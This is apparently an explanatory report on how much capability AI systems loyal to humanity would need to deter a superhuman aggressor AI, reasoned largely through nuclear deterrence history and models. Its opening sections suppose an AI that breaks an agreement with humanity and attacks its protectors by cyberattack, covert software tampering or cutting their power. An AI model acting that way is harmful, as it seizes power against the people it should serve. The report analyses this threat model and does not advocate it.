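# How much capability do protective AIs need? Minimal deterrence versus superiority

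## What does it mean to ask how much capability a protective AI needs?

A protective AI is an AI system loyal to humanity whose task is to deter or defeat attacks by other AI systems. The idea comes up in discussions of a future in which several AI systems are far more capable than people, people cannot count on controlling all of them, and humanity's safety depends partly on the ones that stay loyal. Asking how much capability a protective AI needs means asking how strong it must be compared with the AI it guards against. Nuclear strategists debated a similar question for much of the Cold War. Some held that a state is safe once it can reliably punish an attacker, while others held that it needs more and better weapons than its rival. Both positions can be applied to AI, and they differ greatly in what they would require of humanity.

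Suppose there are four AI systems of superhuman ability. Three are loyal. The fourth has its own goals and an agreement with humanity to leave people alone in exchange for, say, a fixed share of the world's energy and computing hardware. It is a potential aggressor AI, meaning one that would attack humanity, or break an agreement with it, if that served its goals. It does not have to hate anyone to be one, and it keeps the agreement as long as that seems like the better option.

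If the fourth system breaks the agreement, only the other three can stop or hurt it. A court can bind a company because the state behind the court is stronger than the company, but no such body stands above these AIs. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) starts from the same absence of a higher authority among states. It contrasts one state's bid for a monopoly on superintelligence (AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks) with a standoff in which rivals deter such bids by threatening sabotage. Whether this kind of reasoning still works when the players are AIs rather than governments, and some of them are guarding a third party, is a separate question.

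### Two answers

On the view modelled on minimal nuclear deterrence, protective AIs need only a capacity to retaliate that survives a first attack and is strong enough to make aggression not worthwhile. They could be weaker than the aggressor, perhaps much weaker. Preble and Ruiz (2026), in *Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn't Matter*, defend the nuclear version, which they call sufficiency. On their account, a state needs a force that can survive any first strike and still inflict unacceptable retaliation. They argue that weapons beyond that threshold add no security and look to the other side like preparation for an attack.

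The rival view, modelled on nuclear superiority, is that protective AIs need most of the world's AI capability and most of its compute (the hardware and running time available to train and operate AI systems), so that an attack would fail. Nuclear superiority means an advantage large enough to win a war, or at least to keep one's own losses tolerable. Strategists call the second aim damage limitation, and a state pursues it by destroying enemy weapons before launch or intercepting them in flight.

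If a modest force is enough, humanity could live beside an AI stronger than its own protectors, and could tolerate losing a technological race by some margin. If superiority is necessary, humanity has to get ahead and stay ahead, and any agreement that gives a large share of compute to a system whose loyalty is in doubt is a mistake.

### Punishment, denial and the first strike

The two answers rest on two ways of discouraging an attack, which the political scientist Glenn Snyder distinguished around 1960. *Beyond deterrence* (2023) restates his distinction. A defender can threaten losses far greater than anything the aggressor stands to gain, which is deterrence by punishment, or try to make the attack fail, which is deterrence by denial. A prison sentence deters burglars by punishment, and a good lock deters them by denial. Official usage is looser. The Royal Australian Navy (2025) relays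 a complaint from the analyst Richard Dunley that Australia's declared "strategy of denial" leaves unclear what denial means and what kind of attack it is meant to address. From here on, denial has Snyder's narrow sense of making an attack unlikely to succeed.

Threatening punishment has a weakness that locks do not share, because the attacker can go after the punisher first. In 1941 the US Army sent B-17 bombers to Clark Air Base in the Philippines, hoping that the threat of a counterattack would restrain Japan. Crews parked the planes wing tip to wing tip to keep the taxiways clear for a quick departure. Nuclear Policy 101's 2025 lecture *Nuclear Deterrence* recounts that this made the bombers an inviting target, and Japan attacked them on the ground. Japan also attacked the battle fleet that Roosevelt had moved forward to Pearl Harbor. In both places, the force meant to prevent a war gave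 Japan a reason to begin it with a surprise attack.

A first strike is an opening attack meant to destroy or disable the other side's means of retaliation. A second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate effectively after absorbing a first strike. Counterforce means attacks on weapons and command systems, as opposed to cities or other things the enemy values, so a first strike is counterforce used at the outset.

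In the first year after Hiroshima, experts already disagreed about how much a second-strike capability changes. Many of the scientists who had built the bomb concluded that whoever used it first would win, and experts who shared this view compared two nuclear powers to "two machine gunners in a small room". Bernard Brodie, an analyst at Yale, accepted most of their premises, including that no defence would work, but rejected their conclusion. He argued in *The Absolute Weapon* (1946) that an aggressor that must expect retaliation would suffer so much destruction that even a guaranteed victory would not be worth having. The first task of security policy was therefore to guarantee the retaliation. The argument that a small nuclear force can suffice developed from this reasoning.

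An aggressor AI's first strike might be a cyberattack on the data centres that run the protective AIs, a covert change to the protective AIs' software, or an attack on their power supply. The protective AIs' second strike would be whatever their surviving copies could still do to the aggressor.

### The deterrence condition

It helps to put the two answers into one inequality. Suppose the aggressor AI compares peace with attack and picks whichever has the higher expected value. ("Value" here carries no claim about an inner life. It is a number that describes which option the system would choose.) It then prefers peace if

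**Q > pW + (1 − p)L − rC**

where

- Q is the value of peace to the aggressor, including whatever it expects peace to turn into later;
- W is the value to it of a successful attack, and L the value of a failed one, both before any retaliation;
- p is the chance that the attack succeeds;
- r is the chance that retaliation survives the attack and the protectors carry it out;
- C is the cost that retaliation imposes.

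The right-hand side is what the aggressor can expect from attacking. The aggressor gets W with probability p and L otherwise, and may lose C in either case.

This report builds the inequality above from older ideas. Ellsberg (1960), then an economist at the RAND Corporation, analysed nuclear war in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* as a choice between striking and waiting, in which a government strikes if striking has the higher expected utility. The usual textbook rule, given in the encyclopedia article *Deterrence theory*, is that the cost of the threatened response times its probability must exceed the benefit of the attack times its probability of success. Setting Q and L to zero in the inequality above gives this rule, rC > pW. The longer form matters because an AI with a tolerable agreement has something to lose by breaking it.

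If W = 100, L = 0, Q = 30 and p = 0.5, then without retaliation attacking is worth 50 to the aggressor and peace is worth only 30, so it attacks. Retaliation deters it only if rC is above 20, as with a certain loss of 25 or a one-in-four chance of losing 100. The protectors could also deter it without retaliation by pushing p below 0.3, which makes attacking worth less than 30. Another option is for humanity to offer better terms. The table shows how the required retaliation changes with p and Q.

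| Chance that the attack succeeds (p) | Retaliation needed (rC) if peace is worth 30 | Retaliation needed (rC) if peace is worth 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | none | none |
| 0.5 | more than 20 | more than 0 |
| 0.7 | more than 40 | more than 20 |
| 0.9 | more than 60 | more than 40 |

Minimal deterrence affects rC. Superiority mainly affects p, although a stronger protector can usually also retaliate harder and make a failed attack more painful, which lowers L. Better treatment of the other side raises Q. Japan in 1941 is the standard example of a low Q. Its leaders expected continued peace to be worse than war, so they attacked a stronger opponent despite a threat that would have deterred a contented government.

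The letter r covers several requirements. Some means of retaliation must survive the attack. The protectors must know who attacked them, which can be hard when the attack is digital. Nye, in *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace*, describes cyber threats as plentiful, often ambiguous and hard to attribute. The protectors must also be willing to retaliate after the attack, when doing so may no longer help anybody.

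Also, r and p are not independent. Suppose that a successful attack knocks out every protective AI, so that retaliation is impossible after a success, and that it is certain after a failure. Then r = 1 − p. With the other numbers as before and p = 0.5, the cost C must exceed 40 to deter the attack. With p = 0.9 it must exceed 600, because the aggressor expects to face retaliation only one time in ten. At p = 1 no threat works, however large C is. A protector much weaker than the aggressor can therefore deter it only if its retaliation would still happen after its own defeat. Brodie's argument has this form too, since his aggressor wins the war and is ruined anyway. If the protectors cannot arrange that, minimal deterrence also needs a low p and becomes more like superiority.

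The two routes also differ in how well they protect humanity if deterrence fails, which the inequality does not capture because it describes only the aggressor's side. A minimal deterrent with p = 0.5 and rC = 25 and a superior defence with p = 0.25 and no retaliation both make attacking worth 25 to the aggressor, against 30 for peace, so in theory they deter it equally well. But if the aggressor attacks anyway, through a miscalculation or because its goals are not what humanity took them to be, the attack succeeds half the time against the minimal deterrent and a quarter of the time against the superior defence. Punishment gives humanity very little once it has failed to deter, and this is probably the best reason for wanting more than the minimum.

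Every quantity in the inequality is the aggressor's estimate. A reserve that the aggressor doesn't know about cannot prevent an attack, though it may punish one. An aggressor that wrongly believes it can find and disable every protector will behave as if r were zero.

### What "capability" covers

Debates about how much capability protective AIs need tend to run together three things that can come apart.

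One measure of capability is the share of compute. More chips let an AI run more copies of itself, or run them for longer, and train better successors. The share is easy to state as a percentage, which may be why proposals for superiority tend to use it. It is also the natural measure for alignment researcher Paul Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption, which holds that humans with aligned AIs can gain influence as effectively as an unaligned AI can, in proportion to their resources.

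Capability can also mean the quality of the models, or how well a system thinks and acts with the compute it has. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2022) uses the term in this sense, counting a system's capability as advanced if it outperforms the best humans at tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, persuasion, and business, military or political strategy. Model quality and the quantity of compute can partly substitute for each other. Hendrycks and colleagues treat a state's power as depending on both the capability of its AI systems and the number of chips it has to run them.

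Capability also includes survivable means of action: copies, communication links, machines, money and legal authority that would still work after a first strike. A large share of compute does not guarantee any of these. Hendrycks and colleagues also regard data centres as hard to defend, and a protector that ran nine-tenths of the world's chips in a dozen known buildings would be as exposed as the bombers at Clark Field. Conversely, a protector with a mediocre model and one per cent of the chips would be weak by the usual measures, but it might still deter an aggressor if it had copies the aggressor could not find and a reliable way to cut the power to the aggressor's data centres.

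These kinds of capability affect the inequality differently. Survivable means of action mostly raise r. A larger share of compute and better models mostly lower p, by making it easier to detect and repel an attack. Better models on the aggressor's side raise p and lower r, since a cleverer attacker is more likely to win and more likely to find what the protectors have hidden. A protector could have plenty of one kind of capability and still fail for lack of another, so no single number can answer "How much capability?"

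### What evidence there is

No one has observed a conflict between superintelligent AIs, so the evidence comes from theory, the history of nuclear weapons, and the behaviour of much weaker AI systems.

We can use theory to work out what follows from given values of p, r and C, as in the example above, but not to find the values themselves. Nuclear history offers more evidence, but it is hard to interpret. Nuclear Policy 101 points out that proving deterrence succeeded requires proving why something did not happen, whereas its failures cause visible damage. The record is therefore more reliable evidence of what makes a deterrent fail, such as parking its forces in a row, than of how small a deterrent can safely be.

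Nye calls the nuclear analogy misleading for cyberspace, where much hostile behaviour is closer to crime, which states deter only imperfectly. Besides punishment and denial, he says attackers are held back by entanglement (each side depends on what an attack would damage) and norms. Either could matter between AIs. In the inequality, entanglement would make war less attractive relative to peace even if no one retaliated. But a single attack meant to defeat humanity's protectors for good is less like crime than like the surprise attack that nuclear planners feared, so Nye's objection may apply more to small breaches of an agreement than to an attempt to seize everything.

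Experiments with existing AI systems at least test the right kind of agent. They can show how these systems respond to threats and offers in a simulated conflict. But the stakes are artificial, and a system that gives in to a threat today might do so only because it cannot yet work out how to disarm whoever made the threat.

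## How small can a nuclear deterrent be?

The argument for a small nuclear force starts from its purpose. In *Implications for Military Policy* (1946), Brodie wrote that armed forces had existed mainly to win wars, and that from now on their "chief purpose must be to avert them". He thought it would make "relatively little difference" if one power had more bombs than its opponent and was better prepared to resist them, since even the winner would be ruined. He also thought a good chance of retaliation, or even the attacker's belief in one, was enough to deter an attack. In the deterrence condition, this means r can be well below 1 if C is enormous.

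Brodie's case for indifference to numbers assumes that the opponents are at a roughly similar technical level and that an attacker cannot hide its identity. Retaliation deters nobody if only one side has the bomb, and he thought a concealed monopoly, in which one power secretly breaks a disarmament agreement, would be among the most disastrous situations imaginable. He also allowed that one side could be so superior in the air that it ranged freely over enemy territory while largely keeping the enemy out of its own, and that this would still matter somewhat in an atomic war. He dismissed the worry that a victim might not know who had attacked it as "almost too preposterous to be worth answering", since there were only two or three powers of the first rank.

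### From a principle to a number

By the late 1950s the US Navy was building submarines that could stay hidden at sea with their Polaris missiles. Admiral Arleigh Burke, the chief of naval operations, argued that a fixed number of these submarines would be enough, however many missiles Moscow built. This idea became known as finite deterrence. A 1976 study aid for Air Command and Staff College students, abridged in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In the Shadow of MAD* (2001), describes it as a reasonable number of almost invulnerable missiles aimed only at Soviet cities and industry. It requires no superiority and little or no defence, and it is relatively cheap. The main objection to the strategy in the study aid is that it would leave allies unprotected and lead them to build their own weapons.

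Robert McNamara, the defence secretary from 1961 to 1968, put official figures on a similar idea. In 1962 he had argued publicly for striking enemy forces and sparing cities, at least at first. The Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, responded by asking for some 10,000 Minuteman missiles. McNamara kept asking his aide William Kaufmann what the limit was, and they settled on "assured destruction", which meant that the United States had to be able to destroy half of Soviet industry and 20 to 25 per cent of the Soviet population after absorbing a surprise attack. McNamara's staff reckoned that bombers, land-based missiles and submarines should each be able to deliver the equivalent of 400 megatons.

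Two of McNamara's analysts, Alain Enthoven and Wayne Smith, later published the calculation behind the 400.

| One-megaton warheads delivered | Soviet population killed | Soviet industry destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15% | 59% |
| 200 | 21% | 72% |
| 400 | 30% | 76% |
| 800 | 39% | 77% |

About 200 warheads already meet the stated criterion. The case for 400 is that doubling the force again would destroy only one more percentage point of industry. The table shows where extra warheads stop adding much damage, but not what Soviet leaders feared. Looking back in 1996, Kaufmann called assured destruction a "white lie" and a device to "fend off the Air Force". General Russell Dougherty, a former head of the Strategic Air Command, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that planners never targeted cities. The doctrine also did not produce a small arsenal. *Minimum Deterrence* (Payne 2013) puts the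 American stockpile at about 31,000 weapons in 1967, including tactical and defensive ones. The 400-megaton figure is best read as a budgeting rule and is little help in estimating how much deterrence requires.

The political scientist Robert Jervis gave a better argument for limiting the size of an arsenal. In earlier wars, an army had to beat the enemy's army before it could do its worst to the enemy's country, so relative strength decided who suffered. With nuclear weapons, the losing side can still destroy the winner. Once both sides can do this after absorbing any attack, additional warheads do not protect a country's own cities and add little to the other side's fear of retaliation. Matthew Kroenig disputes this, arguing that the side with more weapons pushes harder in a crisis and is more likely to prevail. Even if Jervis is right, his argument applies only once retaliation is assured,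 and it does not establish how many weapons that requires.

In 2010 James Forsyth, Chance Saltzman and Gary Schaub put the minimum for the United States at 311 warheads, with 192 on submarines, 100 on land-based missiles and 19 on bombers. Payne, in Strategic Studies Quarterly's *2016 United States Strategic Command Deterrence Symposium Special Edition* (2016), quotes them as reasoning that no state could withstand that sort of punishment and no leader would run that sort of risk.

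### Ten bombers against ten thousand missiles

In the 1950s the journalist Richard Rovere wrote that if the Russians had 10,000 warheads with a missile for each, and the United States had ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers, aggression would still be folly. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, the RAND analyst Wohlstetter (1958) replied that Rovere had assumed the ten bombs would arrive. Even if the bombers were at ten separate sites, in shelters that could survive anywhere outside the bomb crater, Wohlstetter put each one's chance of surviving the attack aimed at it at about one in a million. Any bombers already airborne would have to get past air defences on full alert. And if all ten bombs did arrive, modest civil defence might keep the damage tolerable.

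He listed six hurdles that a retaliatory force has to clear:

1. It must operate in peacetime at an affordable cost, without accidents or false alarms.
2. It must survive the attack.
3. Someone must decide to retaliate and get the order through.
4. The weapons must reach enemy territory.
5. They must penetrate its active defences, such as fighters and missiles.
6. They must destroy their targets despite shelters, dispersal or evacuation.

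The attacker can study all six, concentrate on the weakest and choose when to strike. Wohlstetter worked out from congressional testimony that the average American bomber flew 31 hours a month, or about 4 per cent of the time, and not always with bombs aboard. Many people believed that a third of the bombers were in the air at any time. He also warned Americans not to take comfort in their uncertainty about how many missiles the Soviets had and how accurate they were, because the Soviets knew and would not be deterred by American ignorance.

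People often cite Wohlstetter's paper against small arsenals, but its argument is equally strong against the idea that large ones are safe. He thought that matching the enemy's weapons missed the point, since one outmoded bomb dropped from an obsolete aircraft might destroy a great many jets and missiles on the ground. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, a commentary with the same title as his paper, concluded that deterrent strength must be "overwhelming — not marginal". That goes further than his argument, because adding bombers at the same exposed bases mostly gives the first strike more to destroy.

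### The sizing sum

The hurdles turn the size of the force into a matter of division. If D warheads must get through, a fraction s survives the first strike, a fraction a of the survivors works, and a fraction b of those penetrates the defences, then the force needs

**N = D / (s × a × b)**

warheads. For 50 delivered, with 25 per cent survival, 80 per cent reliability and 90 per cent penetration, that is 50 / 0.18, or about 278. On the same assumptions the 311 warheads proposed by Forsyth and his co-authors would deliver 56.

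| Share surviving the first strike | Warheads needed to deliver 50 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 139 |
| 25% | 278 |
| 10% | 695 |
| 5% | 1,389 |

So two governments could agree on how much damage is enough to deter an attack and still want arsenals that differ in size by a factor of ten. An observer can't infer a government's doctrine from the size of its arsenal alone.

The sum uses averages, which don't show the chance that no warheads arrive. Suppose the 278 warheads are on four submarines, each with an independent one-in-four chance of surviving. On average one submarine survives and delivers about 50 warheads, but there is a 32 per cent chance (0.75 to the fourth power) that all four are lost and nothing arrives. Now suppose three submarines are always in port and certain to be lost, while the fourth is at sea and can't be found. The survival rate is still 25 per cent, but retaliation is close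 to certain. The deterrence condition requires a high r, and a government can sometimes raise r by a lot without adding warheads.

Some failures would also stop every weapon at once. If an attack kills everyone who can give the order to launch, or cuts the links that carry it, it doesn't matter how many missiles are left. Brodie worried about this in 1946 because the whole American executive, including its line of successors, was in one city. A similar calculation would apply to protective AIs, with copies and means of sabotage in place of warheads, and it would also have to account for failures that could disable them all at once.

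### States that kept small arsenals

China is the most important case. For decades it had only a handful of missiles that could reach the continental United States. *Revealed Preference and the Minimum Requirements of Nuclear Deterrence* (Boyd 2016) cites Taylor Fravel and Evan Medeiros, who call China's policy "assured retaliation", under which a few survivable weapons are enough if they can do unacceptable damage. The Chinese general Pan Zhenqiang defined the threshold as a devastating counter-attack on one or two big American cities.

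China probably could not have managed even that. In 2006 Keir Lieber and Daryl Press modelled an American first strike on China's 20 silo-based intercontinental missiles and estimated the chance of destroying all of them at well above 95 per cent. The United States never attacked, but it had no pressing reason to, so this is weak evidence that the force was adequate. It shows only that a small and probably vulnerable arsenal did not lead to war in those circumstances.

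China has since moved away from these numbers. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that China had about 600 warheads in January 2025, and the Pentagon expects more than 1,000 by 2030. Satellite images published in 2021 showed China building some 300 new missile silos. Analysts disagree about whether it is repairing its ability to retaliate, seeking cover for conventional aggression, or competing for superiority. The total can't settle this, because even a large arsenal might deliver few warheads after a first strike. By the sizing sum, if only 5 per cent of China's 600 warheads survived, 80 per cent of those worked and missile defences stopped half of the rest, 12 would get through, which is more than Pan asked for but hardly enough to win a war.

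The silos are ambiguous too. Once located, they are easy targets, although an attacker has to use at least one warhead on each. If China plans to launch its missiles on warning of an attack, they are more likely to escape destruction but also more likely to be launched by mistake. On balance, the growth so far looks more like an attempt to restore survivability than a bid for superiority, because the institute estimated the military stockpiles of the United States and Russia at about 3,700 and 4,300 warheads. Enough accurate missiles to threaten most American silos would be better evidence of a change of doctrine than any total number of warheads.

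Britain, with about 225 warheads, is closest to the Navy's original idea. It relies entirely on four missile submarines and tries to keep one at sea at all times. In 2021 it raised the ceiling on its stockpile to 260. India, with about 180, has promised not to use nuclear weapons first. Boyd reports that Ashley Tellis described its posture as "delayed—but assured—retaliation", which puts certainty ahead of speed. Indian strategists have thought very little was needed to deter China. One wanted to be able to hit five cities, another thought three would do, and K. Subrahmanyam wrote that one bomb on one city was already unacceptable.

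The institute estimated that France had about 290 warheads. In March 2026 President Emmanuel Macron announced that France would build more and stop publishing the total. French submarines at sea were already hard to find, so survivability explains the increase less well than it explains China's silos. Penetration could explain part of it. If better defences cut the share of warheads getting through from 90 to 60 per cent, the force of 278 in the example would have to grow to 417 to get the same number through. Macron also wants the French deterrent to do more for European allies, which is a larger task than minimal deterrence.

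### Nobody knows what deters

Payne led the study for the National Institute for Public Policy, and the former defence secretary James Schlesinger chaired its senior reviewers. Payne collects the figures that advocates of minimal deterrence have offered with great confidence, including "several" second-strike weapons, the ability to strike ten cities, 100 warheads and 500 warheads. He argues that no one can know what size of force will be enough, because a threat works only if the opponent understands it, believes it, values what it endangers, controls its own forces, and fears retaliation more than backing down. Leaders vary too much for anyone to promise all of this in advance.

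He cites the Japanese war minister Korechika Anami, who wanted to fight on after Hiroshima even if it meant the destruction of Japan, and the Cuban leadership, which urged a Soviet nuclear attack on the United States in 1962 while recognising that Cuba would be destroyed. He also notes that Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in 1973 despite its presumed nuclear weapons, and that Argentina seized the Falkland Islands from nuclear-armed Britain in 1982.

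These cases undermine confident claims that a particular number of weapons is enough, but they give much less support to arguments for a larger number. Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba when the United States had a large lead in strategic weapons, and it's hard to believe that another thousand British warheads would have stopped Argentina from invading the Falklands. Payne argues, however, that Soviet nuclear inferiority profoundly affected how the Cuban crisis ended. In his later article, he admits that both approaches involve speculation but calls the larger and more varied force more prudent. That is a reasonable argument for extra weapons as insurance, but it doesn't establish how many are needed.

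His argument about what opponents value is stronger. Minimal deterrence usually threatens cities and industry because a few weapons can destroy them. Harold Brown, defence secretary under President Carter, wanted to threaten what Soviet leaders valued most, possibly their military forces and their hold on power. There are many such targets, and some are well protected. If Brown was right about the Soviet leadership, D is far larger than 50, and a force that could wreck the Soviet economy might still have been too small to deter them.

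Payne also argues that a small force can invite an attack. One plan he examines would leave the United States with ten missile submarines and ten bombers at two or three bases. An enemy that learned to track the few submarines at sea could destroy nearly the whole force with a handful of weapons, so it would have a strong reason to invest in tracking them. A disarming strike on the force planned under the New START treaty, which includes hundreds of silos, would take at least 400 to 500 warheads, and some American weapons would probably survive. Payne accepts that submarines may well be safe now, but he objects to relying entirely on their staying safe for 50 years.

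This is a serious problem for a force that depends on submarines alone, as Britain's does. It is less serious for the 311-warhead force of Forsyth and his co-authors, which also includes 100 land-based missiles and a few bombers. Payne doubts that so much variety is practical at very low numbers, though he writes more about the dangers of doing without it than about the cost of keeping it.

### How much risk leaders accept

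Boyd infers how much nuclear damage American leaders would tolerate from what they do and spend to avoid it, much as economists infer what consumers want from what they buy. The United States has installed some 1,400 radiation detectors at its own ports and helped put others at nearly 500 border crossings and airports in the former Soviet Union. It invaded Iraq partly over fears about a nuclear programme. Boyd concludes that a state able to set off a single bomb in an American city may be able to deter the United States.

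Boyd considers the objection that scanning cargo for bombs is cheap and gives up nothing important, whereas a president might accept a terrible risk to defend a vital interest. He finds it hard to believe that one person could consciously hold two such different attitudes to a nuclear explosion. But people do accept risks in an emergency that they would pay to avoid on an ordinary day, so the port detectors are weaker evidence than he suggests.

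During the Berlin crisis of 1961, President Kennedy considered a plan for a first strike on Soviet nuclear forces. The United States had an enormous advantage, and satellites had shown that the Soviet Union had only eight intercontinental missiles. But Kennedy was not confident that a strike would destroy all of them. The prospect of missing some was enough to discourage him, even though the Soviet force would have failed most of Wohlstetter's tests.

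Boyd adds that disarming a nuclear state completely may be impossible. The International Atomic Energy Agency counts 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb, and China has about 1.8 tons of weapons-grade material, enough for some 225. Even after losing every missile, a government could build a crude weapon over weeks or months and smuggle it in by boat. He concedes that the attempt might well fail, but argues that a cautious attacker could not count on it failing.

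South Africa's experience suggests that a weak state might not retaliate even if it could. It secretly built six bombs, partly in case Soviet-backed forces invaded, but its officials never agreed on what to do if threatening to use them failed. One official thought that using them would be a "suicidal act", because the Soviet Union would then destroy the country. Boyd answers that an attacker cannot rely on its victims to be that rational, or on every military commander to wait for orders. On this view, a small deterrent works partly because people may behave irrationally after a catastrophe, which is plausible but makes r very hard to estimate.

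Lieber and Press object that leaders who start great wars gamble with more than the loss of a city. Boyd replies that critics have to go back 70 years for evidence. The two sides are mostly describing leaders in different situations. Kennedy governed a rich country that had much to lose from war, so his Q in the deterrence condition was high and a modest rC was enough to deter him. Anami was losing a war, and the governments of Egypt and Syria wanted back land that Israel held. Q was low for all of them, and nobody can say with confidence how large an arsenal would have deterred them.

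## Why did nuclear powers seek superiority, and did it help them?

Matthew Kroenig, a political scientist at Georgetown University, thinks a few dozen nuclear weapons on submarines would have assured the United States' ability to retaliate. The country instead built thousands and aimed many of them at enemy forces, a policy that Jervis and other academics called illogical. Kroenig thinks officials understood something the academics missed. He argued this first in an article, *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (Kroenig, 2013), and then in a book, *The Logic of American Nuclear Strategy* (2018).

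### Who gives way first

Kroenig agrees with his opponents that no sane leader will deliberately attack a country that can retaliate with nuclear weapons. But a dispute between two such countries can still escalate out of control. Each side can raise that danger, for example by putting bombers on alert, and wait for the other to back down. Strategists call this brinkmanship. The side willing to run the greater risk of war gets its way, unless war breaks out first. Kroenig adds that a state that would suffer less in a nuclear war can accept a higher chance of one, so its opponent should back down sooner or avoid the dispute altogether.

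Some simple algebra makes the claim easier to examine. Suppose a state gains v if it stands firm and the other side yields, loses D if war breaks out, and gets nothing if it yields itself. With a chance k of war, standing firm is worthwhile as long as (1 − k)v − kD is above zero, which means

**k < v / (v + D)**

(Full models of brinkmanship are more complicated, because the risk rises in steps and neither side knows how much the other will bear.)

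| State | Value of winning the dispute (v) | Cost of war (D) | Highest risk worth running |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 90 | 10% |
| B | 10 | 190 | 5% |
| C | 40 | 190 | 17% |

If the danger rises slowly in a dispute between A and B, B gives up once the danger reaches 5 per cent, and A gets its way. C would lose as much in a war as B, but it cares four times as much about the issue, so it holds out longer than A or B. Kroenig accepts that stakes also matter, so superiority is only one influence on the outcome in his theory.

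This bargaining claim is easy to confuse with claims about damage limitation, which lowers D, and about a disarming strike, which would bring r, the chance of retaliation in the deterrence condition, almost to zero. A state can have a bargaining advantage without being able to disarm anybody, or even to keep its own losses tolerable. Kroenig himself calculated that Russian retaliation would destroy 12 American cities.

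His theory favours aiming at enemy weapons and measures the harm of war in civilian deaths. Preble and Ruiz think this is a contradiction, but the two positions are reasonably consistent, because destroying a missile in its silo prevents it from killing people in a city.

Charles Glaser of George Washington University makes a better objection in *Roundtable, Volume X, No. 25* (Goldgeier, Glaser and colleagues, 2019), where three reviewers criticise Kroenig's book and Kroenig replies. Glaser agrees that one warhead is very different from ten, but doubts that the difference between hundreds and thousands matters. Once tens of warheads have hit major cities, ports and power systems, the economy and society may collapse, and further explosions make little difference. Kroenig answers that millions of people would still be alive, and that officials have a duty to protect them.

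The figures behind McNamara's 400 megatons partly support each of them, since doubling the attack added almost nothing to the damage to industry but raised deaths from 30 to 39 per cent. Suppose leaders count only deaths, so that D is 30 for the better-armed side and 39 for the other, and each has a stake of 1. The better-armed side will then run a risk of up to 3.2 per cent, and the other up to 2.5 per cent. This advantage disappears if the other side cares 30 per cent more about the issue, and no government can judge its opponent's motives that precisely.

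It isn't even clear how to tell which side would suffer less. T. Negeen Pegahi of the US Naval War College, another of the reviewers, imagines a country of a billion people that would lose 34 million and a country of 100 million that would lose 33 million. By Kroenig's method, the second country is superior, although it would lose a third of its people and the first only about 3 per cent.

### Forces that may not stay hidden

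Superiority would be worth much more if it allowed a state to find and destroy the other side's weapons. In 2006 Lieber and Press, who also modelled the attack on China's silos, argued that the United States had achieved this kind of nuclear primacy or was about to. They developed the argument in 2017 and in a 2020 book, citing more accurate weapons and better sensors.

A warhead's chance of destroying a missile silo depends heavily on its accuracy. In the standard formula, the chance that one working warhead destroys a silo is 1 − 0.5^((R/E)²), where R is the distance within which the explosion destroys the silo and E is the distance from the target within which half of all warheads land. If R and E are equal, the chance is 50 per cent. Halving E raises it to 94 per cent. Achieving the same gain with a bigger warhead would take eight times the explosive yield, because R grows only with the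 cube root of the yield.

Submarines and truck-mounted missiles rely on concealment rather than concrete for protection, so an attacker has to find them first. Austin Long and Brendan Green studied American efforts to track Soviet submarines and mobile missiles during the Cold War, and concluded that these forces were more vulnerable than the theory of secure retaliation assumed. *Nuclear balance and the initiation of nuclear crises* cites their work, along with Lieber and Press's, as evidence that states have kept trying to make their rivals' forces less survivable.

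They make a strong case that a hidden force needs constant work to stay hidden. It is less clear that any leader could have used the advantage. A navy with a 90 per cent chance of finding each of ten submarines has only a 35 per cent chance of finding all ten, if the searches are independent. Better sensors, perhaps with AI to sift the data, could improve those odds, but a president who attacked would still risk losing several cities if the intelligence was wrong. Kennedy had been unwilling to take that risk in the Berlin crisis.

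In 2016 Glaser and the physicist Steve Fetter advised the United States against trying to limit the damage that China could do. They thought that doing so might make American threats to answer a limited nuclear attack more believable and help the United States bargain in a crisis. But they thought these benefits small, and expected the attempt to add to the pressure to escalate in a crisis and to worsen relations with China. They had seen more value in such a capability against a country with only a few weapons, where destroying most of them might leave the United States nearly safe. The political scientist Robert Powell pointed out that even against such a country, a government that feels safer may push harder in crises and so become more likely to suffer a nuclear attack.

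### Counting crises

Kroenig tested his theory on 52 observations from 20 crises between 1946 and 2001 in which, by his count, both sides had nuclear weapons. He counted a state as superior if it had more warheads than its opponent, and as successful only if it won, so compromise and stalemate counted as failures. In the article's abstract, which the Rising Powers Initiative reproduces, he reports that superior states were more likely to win, even after he allowed for conventional military strength and for which states get into nuclear crises. *The Correlates of Nuclear Crisis Outcomes*, the matching chapter of his book, reports that superior states were more than ten times as likely as inferior ones to achieve their basic goals.

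In *Survivability not Superiority*, a draft paper from Harvard, Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev (2013) reran Kroenig's analysis. Its 52 observations were 26 pairs of states, each counted twice, once from each side. If the United States beats the Soviet Union in a crisis, the Soviet Union necessarily loses, so the second entry adds almost no information. Kroenig had tried to allow for this by grouping the entries, but a faulty label produced 17 groups instead of 26. Correcting the label made the margin of error about 43 per cent wider. The p-value, the chance of finding an association at least this strong if none exists, rose from 0.003 to 0.039. A further correction for small samples raised it to 0.072, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05.

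That alone would leave a weaker result that still favours Kroenig's view. But the result also depends on several debatable judgements. He included France in the Berlin crisis of 1961, when it had tested a bomb but had no arsenal. He counted India as superior to Pakistan in 1999 and 2001, though estimates of their arsenals overlapped. He changed the outcome of the Sino-Soviet clashes of 1969 from a stalemate in the standard data set to a Soviet victory, and that of Korea in 1950 from a Soviet victory to a stalemate. Higgins and colleagues calculated how much doubt about such choices would make the finding fail even a looser significance test, with a cut-off of 0.10. If all their proposed changes are considered, giving each a 5 per cent chance of being right is enough.

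They also found that the state with more warheads nearly always had stronger conventional forces too, a problem that more careful coding can't fix. The only exceptions were two superpower disputes, over Angola and Afghanistan. With so few exceptions, a statistical model has to extrapolate to estimate what would have happened if a state had been strong in one way and weak in the other. Higgins and colleagues found a more robust association between winning and having a secure second-strike capability, though they warn against drawing strong conclusions from so few cases. This result may have the same flaw, because states without such a capability were probably weaker in other ways too.

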